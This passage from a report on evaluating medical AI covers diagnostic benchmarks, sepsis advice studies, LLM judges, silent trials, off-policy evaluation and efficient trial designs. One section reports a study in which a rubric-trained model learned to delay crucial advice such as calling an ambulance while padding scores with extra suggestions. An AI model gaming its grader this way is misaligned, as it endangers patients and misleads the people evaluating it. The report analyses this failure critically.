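Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded a sample of the diagnoses. Their agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for doctors' answers, and in most of the disagreements the judge was too strict.

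The 2025 version of MAI-DxO scored up to 85.5%, compared with 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, as they would in practice. The 2026 study partly answers this. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that general practitioners and general internists who could look things up scored 36%, compared with 83% for MAI-DxO. But the study did not include specialists, who usually handle cases like these. The study also attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models rather than to the five-doctor arrangement.

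One case from the study, retold in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), involved a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and reached a vague conclusion. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

MAI-DxO has a large advantage in the simulation, but every patient in the journal cases has a disease that somebody eventually identified and thought worth publishing. The cases cannot show how often the system would pursue rare diseases in people with ordinary complaints. The team also tested it on more typical emergency cases from hospital records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 80% on these, 1.7 times the physicians' score, so its advantage is not limited to the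 journal cases. Real patients may still forget symptoms, describe them badly or refuse tests, whereas the gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language. The simulation also ends at the diagnosis, before any treatment that could help or harm. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at an American medical centre.

Published cases may also contain clues that real consultations lack. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of each of 50 recent journal cases, which typically run to more than 1,000 words. Its ten suggested diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases, but it ranked the correct one first in only 12%. The cases were too recent for GPT-5 to have memorised them, so some of its success probably came from good guesses that scored well.

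Testing an AI on real patients' records avoids the artificial clues. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. But those doctors had already treated the patients, so the AI's diagnoses could not change anyone's care.

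### Doctors and AI together

How well doctors do with an AI's help depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. The AI recommended how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure. On past patients' records, its advice had looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in complex cases.

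Each physician read four to six descriptions of complex patients and chose a treatment for each. They received one of three kinds of AI advice on every case except one, chosen at random. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment for each case.

| Advice shown | Decisions the experts rated optimal | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
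| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was usually not optimal, but physicians who saw it made better decisions than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and that choice was often optimal. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Evaluating the AI alone would have missed this benefit. It could also miss harm, because physicians avoided good treatments when the AI wrongly listed them as ones to avoid.

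The evidence that the single recommendation was better than no advice is weaker. The odds ratio for an optimal decision was 1.69 (interval 1.10 to 2.58), but the p-value was 0.077, probably because the team adjusted it for multiple comparisons. The gain over unaided physicians was therefore not statistically significant, unlike the gain over physicians who saw options to avoid.

An experiment like this can isolate the effect of advice on physicians' decisions because they all see the same cases, but it cannot show whether the advice would improve survival. "Optimal" means what five experts preferred, and unaided specialists chose the optimal treatment less than half the time. Either many specialists treat complex sepsis badly or the experts' ranking is open to dispute, and only patient outcomes could show which is true. The physicians also spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision and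 could not watch how a patient responded to treatment.

### When the evaluation changes the tool

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that when developers use a judge's scores to improve a tool, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to evaluate. In their example, software that writes consultation notes leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric does not cover such instructions, the note can still score highly. Developers who keep the highest-scoring version, or train the software on the scores, may then make the omission more common, so that scores rise as the notes become more dangerous.

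A larger test set would reduce the luck that comes with testing many versions on the same patients, but it would not fix a judge's blind spot, because the judge would overlook the same omission however many notes it scored. Using several judges helps only if they have different blind spots, and in the paediatric study the judges agreed with each other more than with physicians.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite two studies in which training on rubrics had this effect. In one, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In the other, a model learned to delay crucial advice, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra suggestions. It did worse than before on physicians' criteria not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients, and much of the evidence on this kind of failure is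 recent.

Something similar may have happened at Penda. Managers told clinicians how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert from AI Consult and how they ranked against their colleagues, so clinicians had a reason to write notes that satisfied a language model. This could partly explain why GPT-4.1, when it rated the notes, found a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues also suggest this, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

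Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing each changed tool with the version it would replace, on cases the developers have never used, with assessors who did not work on the changes and do not know which version they are marking. For a minor, easily reversed change, they consider this enough if developers then monitor the tool in use. Changes that could harm many patients and would be hard to reverse also need a study in real care.

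## What can existing records show without a trial?

Rubrics and simulated cases don't involve real patients, but hospitals have records of millions of them. Researchers use these records to answer questions ranging from how accurate a model is on current patients to how many lives a new treatment rule would save. Bigger claims depend on more assumptions that researchers can't test with the records.

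### Silent trials

In a silent trial, researchers run the model on newly arriving patients, hide its output from clinicians, and compare its predictions with what later happens to those patients. This tests the model on current patients and live data feeds, and shows how many alerts staff would receive.

*The silent trial* describes a model that reads images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have a blocked one. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. The team found that the development and silent-trial groups differed in the infants' ages, which kidney was blocked, and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, note that comparing the two groups beforehand could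 have saved time and resources.

Hospitals also use silent running as a safety step. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an AI read X-rays for a British hospital trust while radiologists worked without seeing its findings. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. There is no standard way to run or report such a study, and a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found widely varying terminology and no formal guidance.

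A silent trial can keep a bad model from reaching patients, and it records how patients fare without the tool, which gives a baseline for later comparisons. It cannot show that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the model's output.

### Before and after the tool arrives

The simplest comparison is between patients treated before and after a tool goes live. Aaron Boussina and colleagues published such a comparison in 2024 for a sepsis model at two emergency departments in San Diego. They used 705 days of records from before the launch to predict how patients would have fared without the model over the next 145 days. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted (interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points.

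This is encouraging, but the calculation attributes to the model the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of infections. The model's alerts can also change who is diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose 110 of every 1,000 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 100 people with mild infections who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 11% to 10% even though the same number of people die.

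Data from hospitals without the tool help separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If the death rate falls from 12% to 10% in hospitals that use the tool and from 12% to 11% in the others, the tool's estimated effect is one percentage point instead of two. This assumes that the death rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. A stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals start using the tool at different times, gives several such comparisons, and it is stronger if the order is random.

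Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom an alert system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The system had monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Because every patient had an alert, the study compares prompt responses with slow ones and does not show what would have happened without alerts. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with obvious sepsis, or on wards with more staff. A patient who died in the first hour also had little time for a clinician to confirm the alert.

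### Copying the trial one would have run

Target trial emulation, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, is a way to avoid errors like that last one. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then follow it as closely as the records allow.

| Part of the protocol | Example for a sepsis alert | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults whose score passes the cut-off for the first time and who have had no antibiotics | Choosing patients by something that happened later |
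| Strategies compared | Antibiotics within an hour of the alert, or only after a doctor has confirmed an infection | Comparing vague groups such as "users" and "non-users" |
| Assignment | Adjustment for every recorded reason why doctors treat some patients sooner | Confounding, as far as the records allow |
| Start of follow-up | The moment of the first alert, for everyone | Immortal time bias |
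| Outcome | Death from any cause within 30 days | Counting outcomes more thoroughly in one group |
| Analysis | Fixed before anyone sees the results | Picking the most flattering analysis |

Immortal time bias arises when patients have to survive for a while to enter one of the groups being compared. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, and a specialist reviews some of them 24 hours later. The review has no effect on survival. In the first 24 hours 100 patients die, and the specialist reviews half of the 900 survivors. One in ten survivors then dies, reviewed or not. In total, 45 of the 450 reviewed patients die (10%), compared with 145 of the other 550 (26%), so a useless review appears to cut the death rate by more than half. If researchers start follow-up for both groups at 24 hours and include only patients alive at that point, the death rate is 10% in each.

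Comparisons can also mislead when the groups are badly defined. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients in one intensive care unit. Doctors first treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add vasopressin. The unit's protocol was to add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% among patients treated according to the protocol and 52.6% among the others. But the first group included patients who never needed that much norepinephrine and so did not get vasopressin. The published percentages imply that they made up 63 of its 98 patients, and they were probably less ill from the start.

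After adjustment for severity, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from the protocol (interval 1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal warns that confounding and time-dependent bias could explain this association. A target trial would enrol patients when they reached a given dose and follow them all from that point.

Emulation cannot replace randomisation, because no protocol can adjust for bedside impressions that doctors act on but do not record.

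### Just above and just below the cut-off

When an alert has a fixed cut-off, researchers can compare patients scored just above it with patients scored just below it. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, depends less on what doctors wrote down. If the alert fires at a risk of 20%, a patient scored at 20.1% triggers it and one scored at 19.9% does not, although the two are almost equally ill. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the alert.

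Suppose 8.0% of patients just below the cut-off die, compared with 6.8% just above it, and the alert raises the share who get early antibiotics from 40% to 60%. The alert then prevents 1.2 deaths per 100 patients. If it works only through antibiotics, it prevents 1.2 / 0.20, or 6, deaths per 100 patients whose treatment it changed.

The design fails if clinicians can see the score itself, or if something else changes at the same cut-off, such as a rule for transferring patients to intensive care. Many alert systems also recalculate the score every hour, so a patient just below the cut-off at nine o'clock may be above it at ten. Data from a silent trial provide a useful check, because outcomes should not jump at the cut-off while the alerts are hidden.

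Rare outcomes are a problem here too. Detecting a fall in the outcome rate from 8.0% to 6.8% takes about 7,500 patients on each side of the cut-off. If 2% of patients have scores within a point above it and another 2% within a point below, the hospital needs records for about 375,000 people. Analysts can use a wider band of scores, but they then have to estimate how risk rises with the score. The result also applies only to patients near the cut-off, so it cannot show whether the alert helps the sickest.

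### Estimating how a new treatment policy would have done

Some AI tools recommend a series of treatments. Off-policy evaluation estimates how such a policy would have performed using patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. Doctors will have done so more often for some kinds of patients than for others, so the method gives each patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

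At each of T decisions, s is the patient's recorded condition and a is what the doctor did. The probability that the policy would choose that action is π, and the probability that doctors would choose it for such a patient is b. If R is the patient's outcome, for instance 1 for survival and 0 for death, then

estimated outcome under the policy = (sum of w × R) / (sum of w)

This version is called weighted importance sampling. If the policy recommends a single action at each decision, π is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose a patient's care involved two decisions, the doctors' choices matched the policy both times, and doctors make those choices for similar patients 80% and 25% of the time. The patient's weight is 1 / (0.80 × 0.25) = 5, so this patient stands in for five.

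The longer the treatment, the fewer patient records match the policy throughout. If doctors match the policy half the time, only about one patient in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) matches it across ten decisions, which leaves about ten patients from a database of 10,000. If three of those ten died, the confidence interval for the policy's death rate would run from 11% to 60%. Even with 95% agreement, only about one record in 470 still matches after 120 hourly decisions.

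Uneven weights make the data even less informative. The effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), is the number of equally weighted patients that would be equally informative. If one patient has a weight of 1,000 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size of all 100 patients is about 1.2. The weights also depend on estimates of b. If doctors made that second choice 10% of the time instead of the estimated 25%, the patient's weight should have been 12.5.

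### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known use of this method in 2018. Their AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest score, or reward. It learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood pressure drugs every four hours. In 79,073 admissions from a separate database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

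Mortality could be lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy for reasons other than the policy being better. Patients with an ordinary course of sepsis tend to get ordinary doses, while dying patients get extreme ones, so matching may partly be a sign of being less ill. Few patients can have had treatment that matched the policy throughout, since there were 25 options at every step.

In 2019 Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team, published guidance for readers of such studies. They advised asking whether the software had access to everything that influenced doctors' decisions, how many patients actually supported the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients.

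### A learned rule for vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. Their model made a yes-or-no decision about this every hour for up to 120 hours. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

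The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, but doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37. The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors by weighted importance sampling (interval 15 to 52). The points measure the model's reward, which combined survival with blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor blood supply to the tissues), organ function and norepinephrine dose, so they can't be converted into lives saved.

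The team therefore ran a second analysis, which compared hours in which doctors did what the rule recommended with hours in which they did not. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when they agreed (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The result weakened under other reasonable choices:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, all three outside databases | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
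| With hospital characteristics added, Pittsburgh hospitals only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| With later rewards counting for less (discount factor 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |

It also lost statistical significance when the model made decisions every two hours instead of hourly, or when all parts of the reward had equal weight.

Few patients received the recommended treatment at the recommended time. Doctors never gave vasopressin to about 6,500 of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended it. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended it and doctors gave it, 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

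The team reported an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both following the rule and surviving by risk ratios of at least 1.46 each to explain the whole result. The same formula gives about 1.27 for a factor that would only bring the confidence interval up to 1. Attentive clinicians who give the right antibiotic early and also start vasopressin early could plausibly have an effect of that size. The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors treated it.

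Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise other problems. The reward gave −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so about 20 small reductions could cancel out a death. The model also used only the patient's current state, so it could treat an improving patient and a worsening one as the same if their latest readings matched. The simple rules it beat were weak comparisons. One started vasopressin only at a norepinephrine dose of 0.7, well above the 0.25 to 0.5 at which doctors often start it. The benefit was also larger than earlier trials suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

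### What happened when a trial tested earlier vasopressin

Neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin rule appears to have been tested in a randomised trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues called for trials before doctors use their rule, and HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the rule in hospitals.

However, a trial has tested the rule's general advice to start vasopressin sooner. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports a randomised trial, published in *JAMA*, in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) describes what seems to be the same trial, with 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals. The trial probably followed the *Protocol and Statistical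 Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, which assigned hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached either 0.1 or 0.4.

Those doses lie on either side of the rule's median of 0.20, so the trial did not test the rule. A rule that picks the right moment for each patient could still help if earlier treatment for everyone does not. Doctors in the trial could also depart from their hospital's strategy, which would dilute any effect. But if an odds ratio of 0.81 applied to overall mortality, deaths would fall from 40% to about 35%. A trial of 3,959 patients would have about a 90% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for randomisation by hospital. The trial therefore makes it less likely that the lower mortality in the records came from starting sooner.

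The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* similarly concluded, from a records study of timing, that the severity of the shock matters more than any fixed time limit for starting the drug.

### Treating AI as an intervention

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should plan for questions like these from the start. Because a tool affects patients only through clinicians' decisions, the paper treats its use as an intervention with an effect on patients that developers have to estimate. It therefore recommends working backwards from the patient outcome to the decision that could improve it, and only then to the model and its training data.

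One example is a model that detects structural heart disease from electrocardiograms. Doctors confirm the disease with a heart ultrasound, so the training and test data can come only from patients who had one. If the hospital runs the model only on patients already due for an ultrasound, it may avoid some unnecessary scans but will not find the cases that doctors miss. To find those, it has to run the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, and a much smaller share of them have the disease. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 77% of positive results would be correct if 30% of patients had the disease, but only 30% would be correct if 5% of patients had it. A developer who set out to find missed cases would have planned for this drop.

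Joshi and colleagues want silent trials and off-policy evaluation to become routine before a randomised trial, which they regard as the ideal test. They accept that off-policy evaluation depends on assumptions that may not hold, and that their approach takes longer and costs more. The vasopressin studies suggest that off-policy evaluation should be used mainly to discard weak policies or choose which one to test. When few patients received the care a policy recommends, a favourable estimate is poor evidence that the policy saves lives.

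### How often do records and trials agree?

The best evidence on how well records can reproduce trial results comes from drug studies. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues used American insurance records to emulate 32 randomised drug trials. The correlation between the effects in the records and those in the trials was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Records can therefore come close to a trial's result when they contain the same kind of patients, treatments and outcomes as the trial would.

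Medical AI will often fall into the second group. An insurance record shows which drug a patient collected and when, but a hospital record may not show whether a clinician saw an alert, believed it or had already reached the same conclusion. In the British stethoscope trial, the non-randomised comparison suggested that the device more than doubled new heart failure diagnoses, but the randomised comparison found no increase. Part of the difference arose because GPs rarely used the device.

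## How can a trial answer the question with fewer patients?

Existing records often cannot show whether a tool helps, so researchers still have to randomise patients. In primary care, a trial that counts deaths and hospital admissions may need well over 100,000 patients. Some designs reach the same power with fewer. Others need just as many but cost less per patient, which helps only where enough patients are available.

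### Randomising only the patients whose care would change

Suppose an AI changes care for 10% of patients and cuts their risk of a complication from 2% to 1%. The other 90% also have a 2% risk, but get the same care with or without the AI. Across all patients, the complication rate falls from 2% to 1.9%. By the usual sample-size formula, a conventional trial needs about 300,000 patients per group to detect that difference.

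In each group, 270,000 of those patients get the same care they would have had in the other group. They have about 5,400 complications per group, and chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 100. Among the other 30,000 in each group, the AI prevents 300 complications in the group that uses it, and chance alone would typically make the counts differ by only about 30. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from patients whom the AI cannot affect.

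Researchers can avoid this dilution by applying both decision rules to everyone and randomising only the discordant patients, for whom the rules recommend different care. Among these patients, the risk falls from 2% to 1%.

| | Randomise everyone | Randomise discordant patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 600,000 | 46,000 |
| Patients randomised and followed up | 600,000 | 4,600 |
| Complications expected | 11,700 | 70 |

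If the rules disagree on a fraction d of patients, the size of a conventional trial grows with 1/d². A trial that randomises only these discordant patients needs the same number of them whatever the value of d, and the number it must assess to find them grows with 1/d. The saving is smaller if discordant patients have more events than the rest. The average benefit across the whole clinic is the effect in discordant patients multiplied by d, which here is one complication prevented per 1,000 patients.

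Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, named this the randomised discordance trial and found it nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial in one published example. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, planned a hypothetical trial of two scans that check whether an infertile woman's fallopian tubes are open. They assumed that the scans disagree in 8.4% of women, and that 58% of those women have a successful pregnancy if doctors follow one scan and 48% if they follow the other. The trial would scan 9,286 women and randomise 780. On the same assumptions, a conventional trial would need about 111,000 women.

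*Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* explains that MINDACT, a large breast cancer trial, estimated each patient's risk from a 70-gene test and from clinical features, and randomised only the patients whose two results conflicted. Patients at low risk on both had no chemotherapy, and those at high risk on both had it. According to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*, the trial enrolled 6,693 patients. Among patients with high clinical but low genetic risk, 94.7% of those who had no chemotherapy were alive without distant spread after five years. The difference with chemotherapy was only 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

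Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) describe two drawbacks of this design in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*. Every patient needs both tests, and doctors know when a patient's results conflict, which may change how they treat that patient. Software largely avoids both problems. A hospital can run two models on every record, show the doctor one output at random and log the other, an approach Hot and colleagues call random disclosure. The doctor does not know whether the hidden model disagreed, but the researchers can still restrict follow-up to the patients on whom it did.

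Comparing an AI with unaided doctors is harder, because researchers have to know what the doctor would have done without it. PRECISE, an American sepsis trial, learns this from the doctor's fluid order. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's algorithm, which uses five vital signs to sort patients into four groups. In earlier analyses, one group appeared to survive more often with balanced fluids than with saline. When a doctor orders saline for a patient in that group, the software randomises the patient either to an alert suggesting balanced fluids or to usual care. The trial randomised 2,012 patients from 361,522 emergency visits. Doctors dismissed 26.3% of the alerts, which still dilutes the measured effect. If the same share of patients kept the original fluid, the trial would need about 1.8 times as many patients as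 it would with full compliance.

### Reusing patients from the previous trial

Models change quickly, but a new version often flags many of the same patients as the old one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, by Michael Nercessian, Wenxin Zhang and colleagues (2025), proposes a trial design called BRIDGE that uses this overlap. It suits models that pick out high-risk patients for an intervention, such as an extra scan. Researchers run the new model on the stored data of everyone in the old model's trial, find the patients both models flag, and reuse their outcomes.

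In the version the paper works through, investigators enrol only patients whom the new model flags, and randomly assign them to the intervention or standard care. The trial estimates

Δ = E[Y(1) − Y(f₀(X)) | f₂(X) = 1]

X is a patient's data, and f₂(X) = 1 means that the new model flags the patient. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the intervention, Y(f₀(X)) is the outcome under standard care, and E means the average. If the old model also flags a share c of these patients, then

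Δ = c × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

The old trial has already measured the first effect, so the new trial has to recruit mainly for the second.

This works only if patients with the same characteristics and the same model output would have had the same average outcomes in either trial, an assumption known as exchangeability. The team's checklist covers four ways in which it can fail:

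- **Population.** Eligibility rules, recruitment and the frequency of the disease should match.
- **Outcomes.** Both trials should define and measure them identically.
- **Intervention.** A flag should lead to the same care. If more high-risk women now take a preventive drug, for example, their cancer rate will be lower than in the old trial.
- **Implementation.** Clinicians should follow the two models equally often, and the models' shared inputs should come from the same kinds of measurement.

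How much a trial can reuse depends on how closely the models agree. The team took the 5% of cases that each new model rated riskiest and counted how many were also in the old model's top 5%.

| Use | Old model | New model | Trained to predict the same thing? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | AI-Density | Mirai | No | 2.5% |
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | Yes | 46.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER | S4-ECG | No | 14.2% |
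| Heart disease | ResNet | S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6% |
| Sepsis | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8% |

Two models choosing at random would overlap by 5%, so the first pair overlaps less than expected by chance. AI-Density estimates how dense a breast looks on a mammogram, not whether cancer will develop. The sepsis figures may be higher than they would be for real products, because the team trained those models itself on one dataset.

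The team then simulated a trial of breast MRI for women whom Mirai flags, assuming that 2% of them would develop advanced cancer and that MRI would cut this by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women, 4,079 of whom would have MRI. If a trial of ImgOnly DL had already been completed, the new trial could reuse 9,503 of its records (46.6% of the total needed) and enrol only 10,889 women, saving about $2.85 million in scans. If the earlier trial were only half finished, the saving would halve.

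The design may not save much time. It can reuse data only from women both models flag, so the new trial still has to find 10,889 women whom only Mirai flags. These women make up about 2.7% of those screened, so finding them would require reading about 408,000 mammograms, as many as the conventional trial would need.

Reusing data from the first trial also carries over any luck in its result. If MRI did nothing but the first trial succeeded by chance, an independent second trial would also succeed one time in 40. By a rough calculation, a second trial that took 46.6% of its data from the first would succeed about one time in six. Investigators who start a second trial because the first went well should therefore also report the result in the newly enrolled patients alone. Δ also leaves out patients whom only the old model flagged, so a good result would not show that the new model is better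 than the old one. That comparison requires both kinds of discordant patient.

### Do clinicians respond to a new model as they did to the old one?

BRIDGE assumes that a flag has the same effect whichever model raised it. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) doubt this because clinicians learn how much to trust a tool. Doctors who ignored the old model's flags when one in ten was correct may act on the new model's flags if one in three is correct.

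Their method replaces BRIDGE's assumption of equal outcomes with a weaker one, that the same output leads to outcomes at least as good when it comes from a more accurate model. A trial of two models can test both assumptions by comparing patients on whom the models agree. The weaker assumption is false if those patients do worse with the more accurate model, while a difference in either direction would count against BRIDGE.

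The test needs many patients. Suppose the flagged patients have a 2% risk of a bad outcome, which the old model's alerts cut to 1.6% and the new model's to 1.4%. Detecting the difference between the two models would take about 58,000 flagged patients per model, nearly three times the total number of patients in each group of the simulated MRI trial. Passing the test in an ordinary-sized trial is therefore only weak reassurance.

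Chen and Oberst also assume that clinicians who receive no alert behave as they would without the model. An ordinary trial with an AI group and a control group can check this by comparing the two groups' patients whom the model would not flag.

Even if both assumptions hold, the trial can't precisely assess some new models. Suppose the old model alerted doctors to the 100 riskiest of every 1,000 patients, and the new one alerts them to 150. Doctors in the trial received no alerts for patients like the extra 50, so anywhere from none to all of them might die under the new model. The overall death rate could therefore fall anywhere within a range of five percentage points, while the whole benefit in the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial was 0.7 points. A model that raises fewer alerts than the old one is much easier to assess, because the trial includes patients who had each of its possible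 outputs.

Greater trust can also harm patients, because doctors may follow a good model's mistakes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that trust improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. In a partly simulated dataset, using whether each prediction was right could narrow the range of possible effects. This method requires the correct diagnosis for every patient, which many trials lack.

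Trial results become outdated as models change. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results were published in June 2026, when GPT-4o, the model behind the tool, was about two years old. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a trial, because an update partway through would make it unclear what the trial had tested. But the result then describes an older version. Chen and Oberst suggest testing several models of differing accuracy in one trial, so that later versions are more likely to resemble one already tested. This leaves fewer patients per model.

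An algorithm's effect can also change as clinicians see more of its output, for instance when they tire of alerts, a problem that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* addresses. A three-month result may not hold in the second year, even if the model is unchanged.

### Adjusting for a predicted outcome

Another source of noise is that some patients were always going to do worse than others. Researchers can train a model on past patients who had usual care, then use it to predict each participant's outcome from data collected before treatment. They include the prediction in the final analysis. This model is separate from any AI that the trial is testing. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each group, then

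variance with adjustment ≈ (1 − ρ²) × variance without adjustment

The number of patients needed falls in the same proportion as the variance. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) estimated reductions of 10% to 30%. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) cites a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial in which the adjustment lowered the variance by 9% to 15%, and notes that the European Medicines Agency has endorsed the method.

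Those Alzheimer's outcomes were test scores, which vary from patient to patient in ways a model can partly predict. The method reduces the number of patients needed by less when the outcome is a rare event. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends it to yes-or-no outcomes, but predictions usually correlate weakly with such outcomes. Suppose 10% of patients have an 11% risk and the rest a 1% risk, so that 2% have the event overall. For a well-calibrated model, ρ² is the variance of the predicted risks divided by that of the outcome, or 0.0009 / 0.0196. Even a model that separates the two groups perfectly would reduce the number of patients needed by under 5%.

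The Kenyan trial fits this pattern. When the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinical officer's experience, the interval for the odds ratio moved from 0.55–1.08 to 0.50–1.03 and got no narrower. Adjusting for a trained model's prediction instead of these few routine variables might have narrowed it slightly.

A bad prediction does not bias the result, because randomisation still makes the groups comparable. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) reports that the false-positive rate also stays under control. However, a bad prediction can leave the trial underpowered if investigators enrolled fewer patients because they expected it to help. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) gives an example in which the prediction is expected to cut variance by 15%. If investigators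 enrol 15% fewer patients and the prediction turns out to be useless, power drops from 80% to about 73%. The paper suggests that investigators might base the cut in enrolment on only part of the expected gain.

### Checking a few outcomes and predicting the rest

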